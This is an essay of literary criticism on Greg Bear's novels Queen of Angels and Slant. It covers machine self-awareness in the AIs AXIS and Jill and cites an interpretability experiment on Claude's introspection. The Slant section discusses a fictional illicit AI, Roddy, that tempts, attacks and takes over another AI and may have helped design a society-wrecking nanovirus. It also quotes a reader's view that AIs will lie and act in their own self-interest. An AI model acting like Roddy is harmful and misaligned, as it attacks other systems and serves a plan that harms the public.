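# Greg Bear's Queen of Angels and its self-aware machines, AXIS and Jill

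## The novel, its therapy of human minds, and the murderer Goldsmith

Greg Bear (1951–2022) was an American science fiction writer. According to Locus' *Greg Bear* (2000), he published his first story at sixteen and his first novel, *Hegira*, in 1979. *Blood Music* and *Eon*, both from 1985, are among his best-known books.

Warner Books published *Queen of Angels* in July 1990. Most of the novel takes place in Los Angeles in December 2047, just before what its characters call the binary millennium. In binary, the notation computers use, 2047 is eleven ones and 2048 is a one followed by eleven zeros, so the year is about to gain a digit. Nanotechnology, the use of machines too small to see, supplies this society with food, buildings, weapons and new bodies. Psychiatrists use it to repair minds, and murder has become very rare. Then Emmanuel Goldsmith, a celebrated Black poet, kills eight of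 his young admirers in his apartment.

Bear sets this crime beside a story about two artificial minds, and uses both to ask what self-awareness is and how much a mind can do without it. Self-awareness means knowing oneself as a self, distinct from others. It differs from consciousness, which means having experiences at all. An animal might feel pain, for example, without any notion of itself as the one in pain. The novel's characters and critics often treat self-awareness and consciousness as the same thing.

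### The four storylines

Three of the novel's four storylines start from the murders.

- Mary Choy, a Los Angeles police detective whose body nanotechnology has rebuilt, has to find Goldsmith. Forensic evidence settles his guilt early, but he has vanished. She follows his trail to Hispaniola, a state made out of Haiti and the Dominican Republic, because its dictator, Colonel Sir John Yardley, is his friend. The man she ends up rescuing there is Goldsmith's brother. Goldsmith never left Los Angeles.

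- Richard Fettle, a failed writer and an old friend of Goldsmith's, arrived late on the night of the killings and so survived. He tries to understand them by writing in Goldsmith's voice, until he feels that Goldsmith has taken possession of him and he thinks about murdering his own lover. He pulls back, and ends the book at peace.

- Martin Burke, a psychologist who lost his research institute in a political scandal, gets an offer from Thomas Albigoni, Goldsmith's rich publisher. Albigoni's daughter was one of the eight. He is secretly holding Goldsmith, and he wants Burke to enter the poet's mind and find out why he did it.

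The remaining storyline follows AXIS, the AI that runs a probe exploring a planet at Alpha Centauri, and Jill, a more powerful AI on Earth that interprets its reports. Both become self-aware. Their plot is separate from the murders, and several reviewers have complained about this. The blogger stoutfellow (2007), in a review also titled *Queen of Angels* and written after four or five readings of the novel, defends the structure, arguing that Jill's story complements the others even though it seems detached. The storylines share the subject of selfhood, since Burke comes to suspect that Goldsmith has lost the self that AXIS and Jill are developing.

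### Nanotherapy, the three classes and the Selectors

Burke explains the treatment to Albigoni in passages of the novel collected as Bear's *The Country of the Mind*, named after the book Burke has written within the story. In Burke's account, a mind consists of many routines, and trouble comes from a bad balance among them. To correct it, the therapist can either stimulate a routine that the patient has discarded or suppressed, or suppress one that is defective or unwanted. Sometimes talking or giving the patient simulated experiences of growth is enough. If not, the therapist can stimulate or suppress routines with chemicals, or operate.

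The therapist operates by sending microscopic surgical machines, a form of nanotechnology that Bear calls prochines, into the brain. They alter the pathways between neurons and close off the places from which an unwanted routine dominates, while tiny sensors monitor the machines and report on their progress. If the operation succeeds, the patient becomes a well-integrated personality who can hold a job and live peaceably with others. A reviewer on Goodreads' *Queen of Angels* page quotes an exchange from the novel in which Albigoni reminds Burke that radical therapy worked only half the time until Burke made the procedures more precise. That improvement completed a fifteen-year change in law and society, after which the state treats criminals instead of punishing them.

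The change also sorted people into classes. The therapied get the good jobs and tend to live in the "combs", enormous mirrored towers. High naturals, such as Choy, are mentally healthy enough to need no treatment and rank at least as high. The untherapied, many of whom refuse treatment, are largely unemployable and often live in the old city, in the towers' shade. Fettle and the artists around him stay untherapied because they think treatment would damage the self that makes the art.

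Readers have mostly shared some of that unease. *Greg Bear's Queen of Angels* (Nanson, 2017) describes the therapy as coercion that makes compliant citizens. Randy Stafford, whose reactions from 1990 appear on LibraryThing's *Queen of Angels* page, calls it a destruction of personality. He concedes that his objection is not quite rational, because anyone who seeks therapy is asking to become different, and Fettle discovers that an untreated weakness can be dangerous. Bear is fairly even-handed, showing a therapied society that is intrusive and class-ridden but has nearly abolished murder.

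Whether Goldsmith had been therapied affects how one reads the murders, and early reviewers disagreed about it. Wexelblat (1992), in a review titled *Queen of Angels*, thought he had been, and took the murders for the moment when the treatment fails. Norm Cook, reviewing the book in 1994, wrote that Goldsmith refused treatment as artificial, and most other accounts agree that he never had any. If so, the murders are not evidence against therapy, which fails only in the sequel, *Slant*. They embarrass the untherapied instead, and Miranda Huereca (2011), in her doctoral thesis *The evolution of cyberpunk into postcyberpunk*, notes that some of Goldsmith's friends see him as a traitor to their cause for this reason.

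Some citizens want punishment back. The Selectors are vigilantes who seize people they judge guilty, often powerful or fraudulent people the police have not touched, and put them under the hellcrown. The device draws out a victim's worst private nightmares and stretches them in subjective time, so a short session can feel like an eternity. Many victims never recover. As stoutfellow points out, the technique perverts Burke's discoveries, so the same knowledge of the mind is used for both therapy and torture.

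The two practices rest on different theories of crime. The therapists see a criminal as a malfunctioning mind with a bad internal picture of itself. The Selectors, on Stafford's reading, appear to assume that a criminal is fully self-aware, chose to do wrong, and could have been deterred by fear. Both theories require a self that controls the person's actions, or at least one that can be restored to control.

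### A mind made of many agents

Burke denies that any human being has a single unified consciousness. His scheme puts the primary personality, the self a person normally identifies with, at the top. Subpersonalities rank below it, but are developed enough to inform or even replace it for a substantial time. Burke's examples are a person's role at work, the role of husband or mother, and the inner models of male and female that the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung called animus and anima. Albigoni asks whether being a poet might count, and Burke replies only with more examples.

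Talents are more limited bundles of skill and instinct that cannot run a healthy person on their own. Burke says an adult has about twenty talents concerned with sex and usually five for anger. Of those five, only two, social anger and personal anger, tend to survive in a well-integrated person past thirty. Routines at the lowest level run the body and maintain the brain, and they almost never reach awareness.

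At any given moment, a person is aware of the primary personality and whichever other parts it is consulting. In Burke's account, the self-aware individual arises in roughly two steps. First, a creature becomes able to treat the elements of its world and its group as signs to manipulate, and so separates itself from them. Then the parts of its mind come to agree on what their messages to one another mean, and this agreement produces an "overseer", the conscious personality. Burke calls the result consciousness, but he describes something closer to self-awareness, since a mind whose parts never reached agreement might still see things, want things and feel pain.

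Stoutfellow compares the scheme to *The Society of Mind*, the 1986 book by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky argued that a mind is a large collection of small processes, none of which has a mind of its own. The comparison partly fits, because the self in Bear's version is also one agent among many, which appears late and organizes the others. But some of Burke's agents are close to being people and could take over, while Minsky's are mostly too simple for that.

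That part of the scheme probably owes more to Jung, who held that all humans inherit deep patterns called archetypes, which surface in dreams and myths. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had praised the novel in a review for its up-to-date cognitive science. Broderick (1996) recalls in a mailing-list post, *Queen of Angels (was re: Brain Hackers)*, that he was "somewhat abashed" when he met Bear some months later and Bear told him that the Country of the Mind rested firmly on Jung and that he had been developing the idea since his teens. This is one man's memory of a conversation, but the novel supports it, since Burke cites Jung repeatedly. Burke has some reservations, though. He has seen the effects of archetypes but never an archetype, and he would not know where in his scheme to put one. The critic Cosma Shalizi seems right when he remarks in *De nos fabula* that Bear had clearly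 absorbed a lot of Jung but used him, "and not the other way around".

All these agents become visible in the Country of the Mind. Burke defines it as a continuous, coherent dream state, built from inheritance, impressions that precede language and everything in a person's life. Each mental structure appears there as a feature of the landscape or as an inhabitant. An ordinary dream cuts through many of the Country's levels at once, like an arrow through a layer cake, and jumbles what it picks up, but an investigator in the Country can examine each level separately.

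To enter another person's inner landscape, Burke needed to read the state of individual neurons for hours at a stretch. The sensors that therapists already used to monitor surgical prochines could do this, unlike electrodes and radioactive tags. The sensors sit in or beside a neuron, measure its state and send signals along microscopic "living" wires to receivers outside the body. These signals let the investigator explore the landscape while awake, as if dreaming lucidly inside someone else.

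### Goldsmith

Albigoni's payment for the job is the reopening of Burke's institute. Burke takes it, and later compares himself to Faust.

Goldsmith seems composed in captivity. He reads on and off in the only book he has with him, a Koran that Albigoni once published, and dismisses Islam as the religion of the slavers. Before anyone enters his Country, the psychologists ask him a set of questions and draw conclusions from his reactions. In December 2006 a reader, Edmund Horner, asked Bear about this scene on the author's website. Horner thought it showed a mind that had entirely lost important human faculties but still seemed healthy and ordinary.

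In a reply preserved in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* (Horner and Bear, 2006), Bear accepts the general idea. He writes that "the possibility of problem-solving intelligence without overt self-awareness" is a consistent theme of his work. He finds it plausible partly because most of his own writing gets done well below his conscious perception. Self-awareness, he says, would serve a social animal, which needs a self-model, an internal representation of itself, to understand its role in the group, predict how others will react to what it does, and guide its behaviour. An individual without a self-model may lose certain inhibitions and behave badly, and this could be one explanation, among others, of serial killers.

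Another reader in the same discussion thought the subject was people who have no conscious experience at all. Bear's answer to Horner does not go that far, and Goldsmith's case does not require it. Goldsmith's self-knowledge is in doubt, but he may well feel a great deal.

Burke and his team then enter Goldsmith's Country and find it desolate. According to Miranda Huereca, its figures of authority trace back to a corrupt family and society, and ultimately to abusive parents, and these memories have merged with much older symbols from Haitian voodoo. Yardley, the dictator Goldsmith admired, also appears there as a kind of icon. Strange figures attack the investigators and force them to flee. What Burke saw looked to him like a possession, and according to Stafford it eventually takes root in him too, evidently through the link.

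A central personality that answers to the name Goldsmith is missing from all this, and Burke suspects that there is none. If so, the poet who reads and judges what he reads is a set of surviving routines with no overseer, good enough to pass for a person. His society would find him hard to deal with under either of its theories of crime. Therapy rebalances the parts of a mind around its primary personality, which Goldsmith would lack. The hellcrown would torment whatever was left, which might not be what committed the murders.

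### Why he killed

Stafford identifies three possible explanations for the murders but does not find that Bear settles on any of them. Goldsmith may have killed his friends to remake himself by permanently cutting off his past. He may have lacked the "prominent personality" that would have stopped him. Or the murders may be the end of a long process that his abusive father began.

Other readers found an answer, but not the same one. According to Kirkus Reviews (1990), Albigoni learns that Goldsmith is the victim of "a sort of demonic possession". Miranda Huereca treats the childhood and the voodoo hierarchies as the expedition's actual findings.

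These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the novel's voodoo, gods "ride" human bodies, and the equivalent in Burke's psychology is a subpersonality strong enough to replace the primary one. Abuse could have destroyed or crippled the young Goldsmith's central self, and a figure made out of his father, Yardley and the gods could have taken its place. Abuse, possession and the missing self would then be stages of one history. The idea that Goldsmith killed to remake himself does not fit this history, because it requires a self that looks at its own life and wants another.

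Bear's remarks in the 2006 discussion do not settle the question. He was writing about killers in general, sixteen years after the novel, and his reply to Horner never names Goldsmith. A few days later he added that psychopaths can read other people extremely well but lack compassion. That is a different defect from a missing self-model, and it arguably fits Goldsmith better, since he kept a circle of devoted followers.

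The strongest explanation of Goldsmith is still that his self is missing. It comes from Burke, who investigated Goldsmith's mind from the inside, and it makes Goldsmith the human counterpart of a machine that can reason without knowing itself. But Burke only suspects this. His team had to flee before it could examine Goldsmith's mind properly, and by then something from that mind had entered Burke's own.

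## How AXIS and Jill become self-aware

Goldsmith may have lost his self, while AXIS and Jill begin without one and acquire it in episodes that Bear places between the chapters about the murders.

### The mission to Alpha Centauri

In 2017, thirty years before the killings, five nations led by China decide to build the first interstellar probe, and the United States reluctantly joins. A reader's review on LibraryThing quotes the novel's account of this decision. The probe's destination is Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, about 4.4 light-years away. AXIS, the AI that runs the probe, searches the planets there for advanced forms of life.

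AXIS brakes by spreading vast wings, which generate electricity as they cut through the galaxy's magnetic field. This gives it more than enough power to keep out the cold of space, but it waits until it is close to the star Alpha Centauri B before growing what the novel calls its "biologic thinker system". (A thinker, in these novels, is an advanced AI.) The mind that later breaks down therefore formed light-years from Earth and has never had company. Wexelblat writes that AXIS "awakens" to find itself closing on a possibly inhabited world. This probably refers to the growth of the thinker, in which case AXIS wakes only in the sense that a computer starts up.

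A radio signal takes more than four years to travel between AXIS and Earth. The reports that reach Earth in December 2047 left AXIS around mid-2043, and a reply would arrive in 2052. Nobody on Earth can advise AXIS or correct its mistakes in time, so it has to interpret its findings alone.

In its first reports, AXIS describes finding life on a planet called B-2, along with structures that look as if somebody might have built them. Cook writes that learning whether this life is intelligent will change how humans see themselves. Commentators on the public text network speculate about it at length. Nanson sees a resemblance to *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem's 1961 novel about scientists who study a planet-wide ocean that may be a mind and never manage to communicate with it.

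Unlike Lem, Bear resolves his mystery. *Book Review* (2015), a detailed and unfriendly post on the blog cthulhuwrites, explains that the structures are natural, a by-product of the tides and of single-celled organisms resembling algae. The planet has life, but nobody for AXIS to meet. AXIS realises that it is completely alone and suffers a mental breakdown, and its messages become evidence about AXIS itself rather than about the planet.

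The human commentators had hoped for much the same thing as the probe, and they too end in despair. Stoutfellow calls their despair ironic because the new kind of mind they hoped to find has appeared elsewhere, built by people.

### AXIS, its simulation and Jill

Because AXIS's reports take years to arrive, the scientists keep a simulation of AXIS on Earth. They use it to analyse the reports and to predict what the real AXIS is doing now.

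Accounts of the novel differ on what Jill is. *Book Review* calls her yet another clone of AXIS, and Stafford calls her a space probe. Both descriptions conflict with stoutfellow's report that Jill monitors the probe from Earth and is more powerful than the AI controlling it. Wexelblat gives the clearest account, describing Jill as a larger program that contains a full simulation of AXIS. AXIS and Jill are therefore separate machines, and Jill uses the simulation to help her interpret the original. Roger Atkins designed both of them.

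Years later, in a 2006 discussion with Horner, Bear made an argument relevant to how good such a copy could be. Writing about free will, he objected to the idea that someone with enough data could compute the future. Very complex systems, he wrote, are "their own most efficient computers", and one can understand such a system only by observing it. If that holds for AXIS, no one can predict its behavior by a shortcut. A simulation good enough to show how AXIS reacts to the news from B-2 would have to react in the same way, including the despair. A simpler one might leave out whatever makes AXIS self-aware. AXIS also grew its thinker at the other end of the journey, where nobody could compare it with the copy.

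### Which machine wakes, and when

Readers disagree about whether AXIS becomes self-aware and, if so, why. Some summaries link the change to the discovery of life. Kirkus Reviews said in 1990 that AXIS becomes self-aware "in its loneliness and despair". *Book Review* reverses the order, saying that AXIS first develops consciousness (apparently meaning self-awareness) and then breaks down when it sees that it is alone. One reader on LibraryThing thinks that the probe never becomes self-aware and just cannot cope with finding nobody.

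AXIS finds life but is still lonely, because that life is too simple to be company. It therefore experiences the mission as a failure, though a biologist would count it a triumph. Most accounts agree that AXIS becomes self-aware, but they don't settle whether this happens before the disappointment or only because of it. The novel's theory of the self depends on the answer.

The order of the two awakenings has also caused confusion. Wexelblat puts Jill "slightly ahead of AXIS". In a review of the sequel, Kirkus Reviews calls her "the first artificial intelligence to become aware", which contradicts what it wrote about AXIS in 1990. AXIS comes first chronologically. Its change, whatever it was, happened in about 2043, while Jill is still not self-aware when the novel opens in December 2047. People on Earth learn of the two events within weeks of each other, which may be why some summaries treat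 them as simultaneous. Jill is arguably the first self-aware machine that anyone can talk to, and she is the one who returns in *Slant*.

Atkins has much better evidence about Jill than about AXIS. He can question Jill and follow up on her answers, whereas he has only old messages from AXIS. He could question the simulation of AXIS instead, but its replies are evidence about AXIS only to the extent that the copy is faithful, and he would need to compare it with AXIS's own behaviour to check that.

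### Jill and the false alarm

At the start, Jill is far more intelligent than any human being but is not self-aware. She knows that she is not. Stoutfellow finds this odd, and says that Jill herself is puzzled by it and by the idea of self-awareness.

Jill could know that she lacks self-awareness, even though this looks like self-knowledge, because a mind can hold facts about itself without realising whom they describe. Suppose a woman reads a medical file with the name removed and concludes that the patient is anaemic. If the file is hers, she has learned something true about herself, but she won't go and buy iron tablets because she doesn't know that she is the patient. Similarly, Jill could have a complete description of a certain machine, compare it with what people report about having a self, and conclude that the machine does not match, without recognising that she is that machine.

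About a quarter of the way through the book, Jill thinks she may have become self-aware. She tells Atkins, who tests her. The long reader review on LibraryThing quotes part of their exchange. He asks whether she is unified, and she says she does not think so. He then asks whether she really thinks this or is only using a figure of speech. "I am of the opinion that it is a true opinion," she answers. Atkins thanks her and tells her it is a false alarm.

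His first question makes sense given the novel's psychology, in which a self appears when the many parts of a mind come to agree. Jill is a complex of many computing and thinking systems, so she might have all the parts without their agreeing.

The second question concerns the word "I". A machine that speaks English will say "I think" whether or not anyone is there to do the thinking, because English sentences need a subject. Atkins wants to know whether Jill means it when she says this. She replies with an opinion about her own opinion, and he is still not persuaded. He seems right to be unimpressed, since a program can keep adding such phrases indefinitely by following the rules of grammar.

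Other signs in the novel are emotional. Stafford notes that Bear treats feeling insulted as a sign of self-awareness, and that the last chapter raises the possibility that guilt and sin are part of it too. Insult and guilt are harder to produce by grammar alone. To feel insulted, a mind must have some view of what it is and what it deserves, and notice that someone else's view of it is lower. To feel guilty, it must recognise a past action as its own and judge it.

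Jill becomes self-aware through her work on AXIS. She has to interpret how the discoveries on B-2 are affecting the probe, and this becomes a struggle to understand selfhood in general. In stoutfellow's account, she works it out in conversations with her builder and with herself, and her story ends in resolution and openness, with the risk that openness brings. Stafford finds the ending darker and contrasts the peaceful Fettle with both machines, which are "decidedly uncontent". The two readings are compatible, since both could describe someone newly self-aware.

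### Does hurt create a self?

The two awakenings suggest a theory that distress can make a machine self-aware. AXIS exists to look for other minds, so it needs some idea of what another mind would be like and how one might respond to a visitor. It finds no one, and this hurts because the search was its whole purpose. AXIS cannot explain the hurt by describing the planet, because nothing is wrong with the planet. It has to represent the one who is alone, and so it acquires a self-model. Jill's purpose has not failed, but she has followed another machine through its collapse. Stafford attributes the two machines' self-awareness to grief, mourning, depression and a sense of betrayal. Mourning seems to suit Jill best, and betrayal could apply to both, since humans sent AXIS out to be alone.

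Stafford also saw the main difficulty. He writes that the machines must be hurt enough to feel indignation, and that this produces self-awareness, "or perhaps the order is reversed". The order depends on the feeling. Plain distress, like an animal's pain, does not need a self, but indignation does, because it includes the thought that somebody has wronged *me*. Betrayal adds the thought that they owed me better. So distress could come before self-awareness and help to cause it, while indignation could only come with it or after it. On this reading, AXIS suffers, comes to know itself as the one suffering, and then suffers in a new and worse way because it knows, so both orders in the reviews are partly right.

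This saves the theory from circularity, but it does not show that distress is enough to create a self, since on the most likely account of Goldsmith, childhood abuse destroyed or crippled his central self. Distress may have both created and damaged AXIS's self, because AXIS breaks down so soon after it awakens. Something besides distress must determine which effect it has. One candidate is the ability to understand what has happened, which AXIS and Jill have in abundance and an abused child does not.

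It is also unclear why a failed search should hurt a machine. An engineer could have programmed the probe to record "no inhabitants" and go on to the next planet. For the theory to work, AXIS must already be able to feel something, so it must be conscious before it is self-aware. Its story therefore works better as that of a conscious machine learning that its experiences are its own than as the birth of consciousness, which is how the novel's readers tend to describe it.

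In 2006, Bear suggested another route to a self, one that doesn't involve suffering. He told Horner that intelligence can solve problems without overt self-awareness, and that living in a group requires a self-model. He blamed the belief that problem-solving needs self-awareness on Western habits of thought, which treat the conscious will as "the only way to get things done". Jill fits his account of intelligence without self-awareness at the start of the novel, when she can do almost anything but does not yet have a self.

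Jill's awakening also fits this idea. She has a builder who talks to her, and her work is to model another mind not unlike her own, which is close to the situation in which Bear thinks a social animal needs to model itself. AXIS fits much less well because it has no group to belong to. One could argue that AXIS was equipped to work out how strangers would react to it, and that when no strangers appeared, it had only itself left to model. But this stretches Bear's statement, which was about people. In the same message, he insisted that human beings are like no machine anyone has designed.

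In that discussion, Nikki, a reader from Idaho with Asperger's syndrome, described a human case closer to AXIS. She wrote that people like her often cannot read body language or social cues and care little for the approval of their peers. If self-awareness were mainly a tool for fitting in, one might expect them to have less of it. But she reported that many of them have long known that something about them was different, even alien, and that many had lonely childhoods. Bear replied that he was somewhere along that curve himself. One reader's testimony cannot establish much about how self-awareness originates, but it suggests that failing to find others like oneself can sharpen a person's sense of being a distinct individual, which is roughly what happens to AXIS at Alpha Centauri.

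### Self-awareness or a good imitation

If Jill announced that she felt insulted, Atkins would have to decide whether she was self-aware or had learned how self-aware people talk. Horner titled the 2006 discussion "Minds that only mimic complete self-awareness", and that worry applies to machines at least as much as to Goldsmith.

Expressions of insult and guilt don't prove that a machine is self-aware, because human writing is full of both and a machine that has absorbed enough of it could produce either. Jill has spent her existence among people and their records, so her words prove little by themselves. Her earlier denials are some evidence that she is self-aware, since she told Atkins that she did not think she was unified, and a machine that merely copied human talk would be expected to claim a self from the beginning. AXIS's breakdown is better evidence than a speech would be, because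 it ruins the mission and nobody wanted it. But machines also break down from ordinary faults, and such a fault in a newly grown thinker might look much the same from four light-years away.

A better test would compare what a machine reports about its inner state with what is actually there. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published an experiment of this kind in October 2025, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A language model's state at any moment is a long list of numbers. Lindsey found the pattern of numbers that goes with a particular concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to the state of Anthropic's model Claude in the middle of a conversation. Claude then had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the thought before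 writing anything that might have given the concept away, so it could not have got the answer by reading its own output. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought.

Imitation of human talk does not explain that result, because Claude could not have learned from human writing which concept Lindsey had chosen. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that a mind must be hurt before it can look at itself, since the experiment involved no loss or grief. But the model failed four times out of five, and noticing a planted thought is much less than knowing oneself as a self. Jill could perhaps have passed such a test at the start of the novel, when she was still certain that she was not self-aware.

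The experiment was convincing because Lindsey knew the right answer beforehand. When Atkins asks Jill whether her opinion is a true one, he can only check her answer against other things she says. His society could check more directly. In a passage quoted on LibraryThing, Burke's receptor tracks activity at twenty-three points in a human brain, and something similar might work on a thinker in the same building. It would not work on AXIS, whose breakdown is more than four years old when the news reaches Earth.

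## Slant: Jill meets another machine mind

At the end of *Queen of Angels*, Jill is self-aware but has no equal to talk to. In the sequel, *Slant*, another machine contacts her and then nearly destroys her.

Tor published the novel in July 1997. Its official title is the single character "/". Paul-Michael Agapow notes in his 1998 review that it opens with Emily Dickinson's advice to tell the truth but "tell it slant". The story takes place in about 2052, the year given by Sauve, in */ [Slant], Greg Bear*. Wright (2009), in *Mariposa/ QoA / Slant connections*, supports that date by noting that Mary Choy is 35 and was born in 2017.

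Most of the returning characters are worse off than before. Choy has moved to Seattle and is reversing some of the changes to her body. Burke has a private practice and no longer enters the Country of the Mind. Self-awareness has not made Jill stable, and she has only recently come through what Agapow calls a psychosis. In a 1997 review for SFRevu, Ernest Lilley writes that she is wondering about her purpose and trying to avoid catatonia.

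### Omphalos and the failure of therapy

Much of the plot leads to Omphalos, a windowless tetrahedron four hundred feet high, named after the Greek word for navel. It stands in the town of Moscow in Green Idaho, a near-independent republic whose rulers sell freedom from oversight. The public believes it is a tomb where the rich lie frozen until medicine can revive them. In the opening chapter, available on Worlds Without End's *Slant* page, an automated voice tells tourists that the building has room for 10,219 patrons and no human staff.

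One of the tourists is Jack Giffey, a fifty-one-year-old robber who has never met a machine he could not beat. He knows that some of the patrons lie in a "warm sleep" in baths of nanomachines, still alive and thinking rather than frozen, and that Omphalos takes in fifty million dollars' worth of knowledge a year. He expects to find an unauthorised AI inside, possibly a thinker. The treasure hardly interests him, since he doubts anyone could sell it. He wants to play against the machine, though he suspects he will lose.

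Omphalos is really a survival fortress. Kirkus Reviews (1997) identifies its owner as Aristos, a secret organization of the super-rich who plan to shelter inside while they destroy society. Their weapon is a "nanovirus", made for them by the scientist Seefa Schnee, which undoes the therapy millions of people depend on. Patients across the country have what the novel calls fallbacks, returning to their earlier mental states. According to Publishers Weekly's *Slant* (1997), they also show signs of Tourette's syndrome, a condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds, and many kill themselves.

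In *Slant*, the therapy fails because somebody sabotages it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bear, Greg* comes close to reading the failure as a verdict on therapy itself when it describes people driven insane by living so closely together at the molecular level. Shalizi thinks Bear rejects the stock objection that such treatment would destroy something essentially human, and assumes that it makes people better.

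The epidemic exposes a weakness that Burke's account of the treatment in the first novel barely hinted at. In *Slant*, the therapied carry tiny machines for the rest of their lives. Pat Bangs, in a library review reprinted on AbeBooks, says that even the stability of society depends on these monitors. Like pacemakers, they help the people who carry them, but anyone who learns to jam them can harm a great many people at once, and Aristos has found a way to do this.

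### What Roddy is

Schnee also built Roddy, the AI that runs Omphalos. Lilley describes her as a radical AI scientist who induced "a little madness in herself" to become more brilliant. The madness was Tourette's, so the epidemic gives her victims the condition she chose for herself. Kelly, a Goodreads reader who has experience of people with a present-day version of the condition, cannot imagine why anyone would choose it. Elanna, another Goodreads reader, objects to the motive Bear gives Schnee, that a woman's brain is not creative enough for top research unless she alters it.

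Kirkus Reviews calls Roddy "a bacteria-based distributed neural network". A neural network consists of many simple units that respond to each other's signals. It stores what it has learned mainly in the strength of the links between units, and any single unit holds little of it. "Distributed" means that the work is spread across the network, without a central processor controlling it. In Roddy, bacteria do the job that neurons do in a brain.

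Real bacteria exchange information by releasing chemicals that their neighbours detect, and by conjugation, in which one cell passes a piece of DNA to another. Shalizi lists bacterial conjugation and emergent computation among the novel's big ideas, and Lilley mentions a scientist in it, Torino, who lectures that sex is really information exchange. Together these suggest how Roddy is supposed to think. A cell that responds usefully to a problem passes on the genes responsible, the response spreads, and the colony behaves differently the next time without anyone having programmed the solution.

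The idea was topical, since in 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman had used DNA in a test tube to solve a small route-finding problem. A mind would be far harder to build. Bacteria take minutes to pass a gene from one to another, while an electronic switch takes less than a billionth of a second, so Roddy would need a huge number of cells to make up for its slowness. Graham Crawford, also on Goodreads, makes the more basic objection that Bear has confused autopoietic systems, which continually produce and maintain themselves, with morphogenetic processes, which give a growing organism its shape. If he is right, the theory behind Roddy is muddled, but that would not prove that bacteria can't compute.

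Roddy's owners use it for more than guarding the building. Perrystroika, whose 2021 Goodreads review gives the fullest account of the ending, says that Schnee is to use Roddy to devise the virus. Kirkus Reviews says only that Schnee distributed the virus, so Roddy could have designed it.

### From the first message to the takeover

Jill lives at Mind Design, the company that makes thinkers. According to the description of the novel on Bear's website, she has never met a stranger of her own kind until she receives a request for contact from Roddy, an AI she does not know and did not help to design. Evidently she has helped to design other thinkers, which would make them more like younger relatives than strangers. Nicholas Barone writes on Goodreads that Roddy apparently does not use the algorithms that gave Jill her sentience. Roddy is therefore close to what AXIS was sent to Alpha Centauri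 to find, a mind that developed independently.

Jill is afraid at first. In Lilley's account, Roddy offers "temptations of freedom and danger" and Jill pulls away. Then she becomes so absorbed in the problems Roddy brings her that she neglects everything else and risks her sanity. These problems seem to come from Roddy's work, because Lilley remarks that whoever created Roddy is asking it some scary questions. Jill also tries to teach Roddy morality.

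Meanwhile, Giffey's team breaks into Omphalos with military nanotechnology that can take almost anything apart and rebuild it as weapons. Kirkus Reviews places Roddy's attack on Jill at about the same time. Roddy takes her over, and she fights for her life. Roddy may want her abilities to defend the building, though this is a guess from the timing.

Schnee's change of mind settles the plot, rather than a victory by either machine. Jill's designer Nathan, once Schnee's lover, has gone looking for her, but he does not stop her. According to Perrystroika, Schnee decides that she has made a mistake, starts shutting everything down, and gives up almost without a fight. Jonathan, an engineer whom Aristos had tried to recruit, smashes a computer with a pickaxe only after she has given up.

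Jill refused Roddy's first approach, but her own curiosity had drawn her in by the time of the attack, which she could not refuse. Her self-awareness did not protect her. It may even have made her easier to tempt, since an offer of freedom means little to a machine that doesn't know it is the one who would be freed.

Giffey is supremely confident about who he is, but during the raid he discovers that he is really someone else. Perrystroika infers that a secret government agency sent him without his knowledge. His problem is the reverse of Jill's at the start of *Queen of Angels*, when she had accurate facts about herself but no sense that they were hers. He shows that a self-aware person can be wrong about who he is, and that somebody else can write a person's self-model.

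### Two upbringings

Jill grew up among people who watched for signs of self-awareness in her and told her when they found none. Atkins builds her in the first novel, but Lilley and Perrystroika name Nathan as her creator in *Slant*. Lilley writes that to Nathan she is the daughter he doesn't have and "very nearly the woman he loves", so she has someone who cares what happens to her.

Schnee built Roddy illegally for clients she despised, who despised her too. Roddy runs a building with no staff, full of frozen bodies and dreaming millionaires. It has learned a great deal, perhaps from the data that Omphalos buys, but little suggests that anyone before Jill tried to teach it right from wrong. Its situation is closer to AXIS's than to Jill's, since Roddy and AXIS both work for distant owners with nobody of their own kind nearby. AXIS broke down, whereas Roddy looks for company and finds Jill.

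It is harder to say whether Roddy is self-aware. John Mort, in another review reprinted on AbeBooks, writes of "two sentient computers" battling for control, and Lilley also treats both as self-aware. The evidence is Roddy's behavior. To tempt Jill, it needs a good idea of what she wants, and to approach her as a stranger, it probably needs some idea of how it will look to her. In Bear's view, this kind of work calls for a self-model. But Roddy could model Jill in detail, as a psychopath might, and still not care what happens to her.

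Bear makes the question harder by telling the story from Jill's point of view and never from Roddy's. Perrystroika considers this choice perverse, because readers only hear about the machine whose actions drive the plot. That is a fair complaint about the storytelling, but the choice also puts readers in roughly Jill's position, having to judge a strange mind by its messages.

### Who is to blame?

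Chris Aldridge, a Goodreads reader with a long-standing interest in AI, takes the battle as an implicit warning that AIs "will lie and act in their own self interest". Roddy's conduct partly supports this, since it attacked Jill, apparently after she had tried to explain morality to it. If it understood her and attacked anyway, it deserves some of the blame.

The rest of the plot also suggests that the people are responsible for the harm. The plan to wreck society belongs to Aristos, which existed to carry it out and hired Schnee for that purpose. Roddy's frightening questions come from its creator. The harm begins to stop when Schnee changes her mind, which suggests that Roddy is neither bad by nature nor beyond anyone's control. Jill, a machine at least as capable of doing damage, spends the book trying to do right.

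However, Jill's example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two machines differ in both design and upbringing. A reader who suspects that bacterial minds are naturally ruthless could say that Jill is decent because she runs on different algorithms. To rule that out, Bear would have needed a Roddy raised by Nathan or a Jill raised in Omphalos. The attempt at moral teaching is the closest he comes to such a test, but it happens late, and the teacher was barely well herself.

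Shalizi's reading fits the plot best. He says that Bear is too smart to write a "mere Frankenstein" story about things people should leave alone. In *Slant*, people can tamper with whatever they like, and their tampering will have consequences, but nothing is waiting to punish them for it. On this reading, Roddy is a consequence of what Schnee and Aristos wanted. It is still neither harmless nor innocent, but most of the responsibility is theirs.

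### How critics received the novel

Shalizi, writing in January 1999, thought nobody was producing better science fiction. He compared *Slant* to John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), which also cuts between several storylines and invented documents to attack the author's own time. Kirkus Reviews conceded that the book "eventually packs quite a wallop" but complained of "complexity without clarity" and a numbing present-tense narrative. Sauve found both *Slant* and *Queen of Angels* boring and expected readers to forget the sequel quickly.

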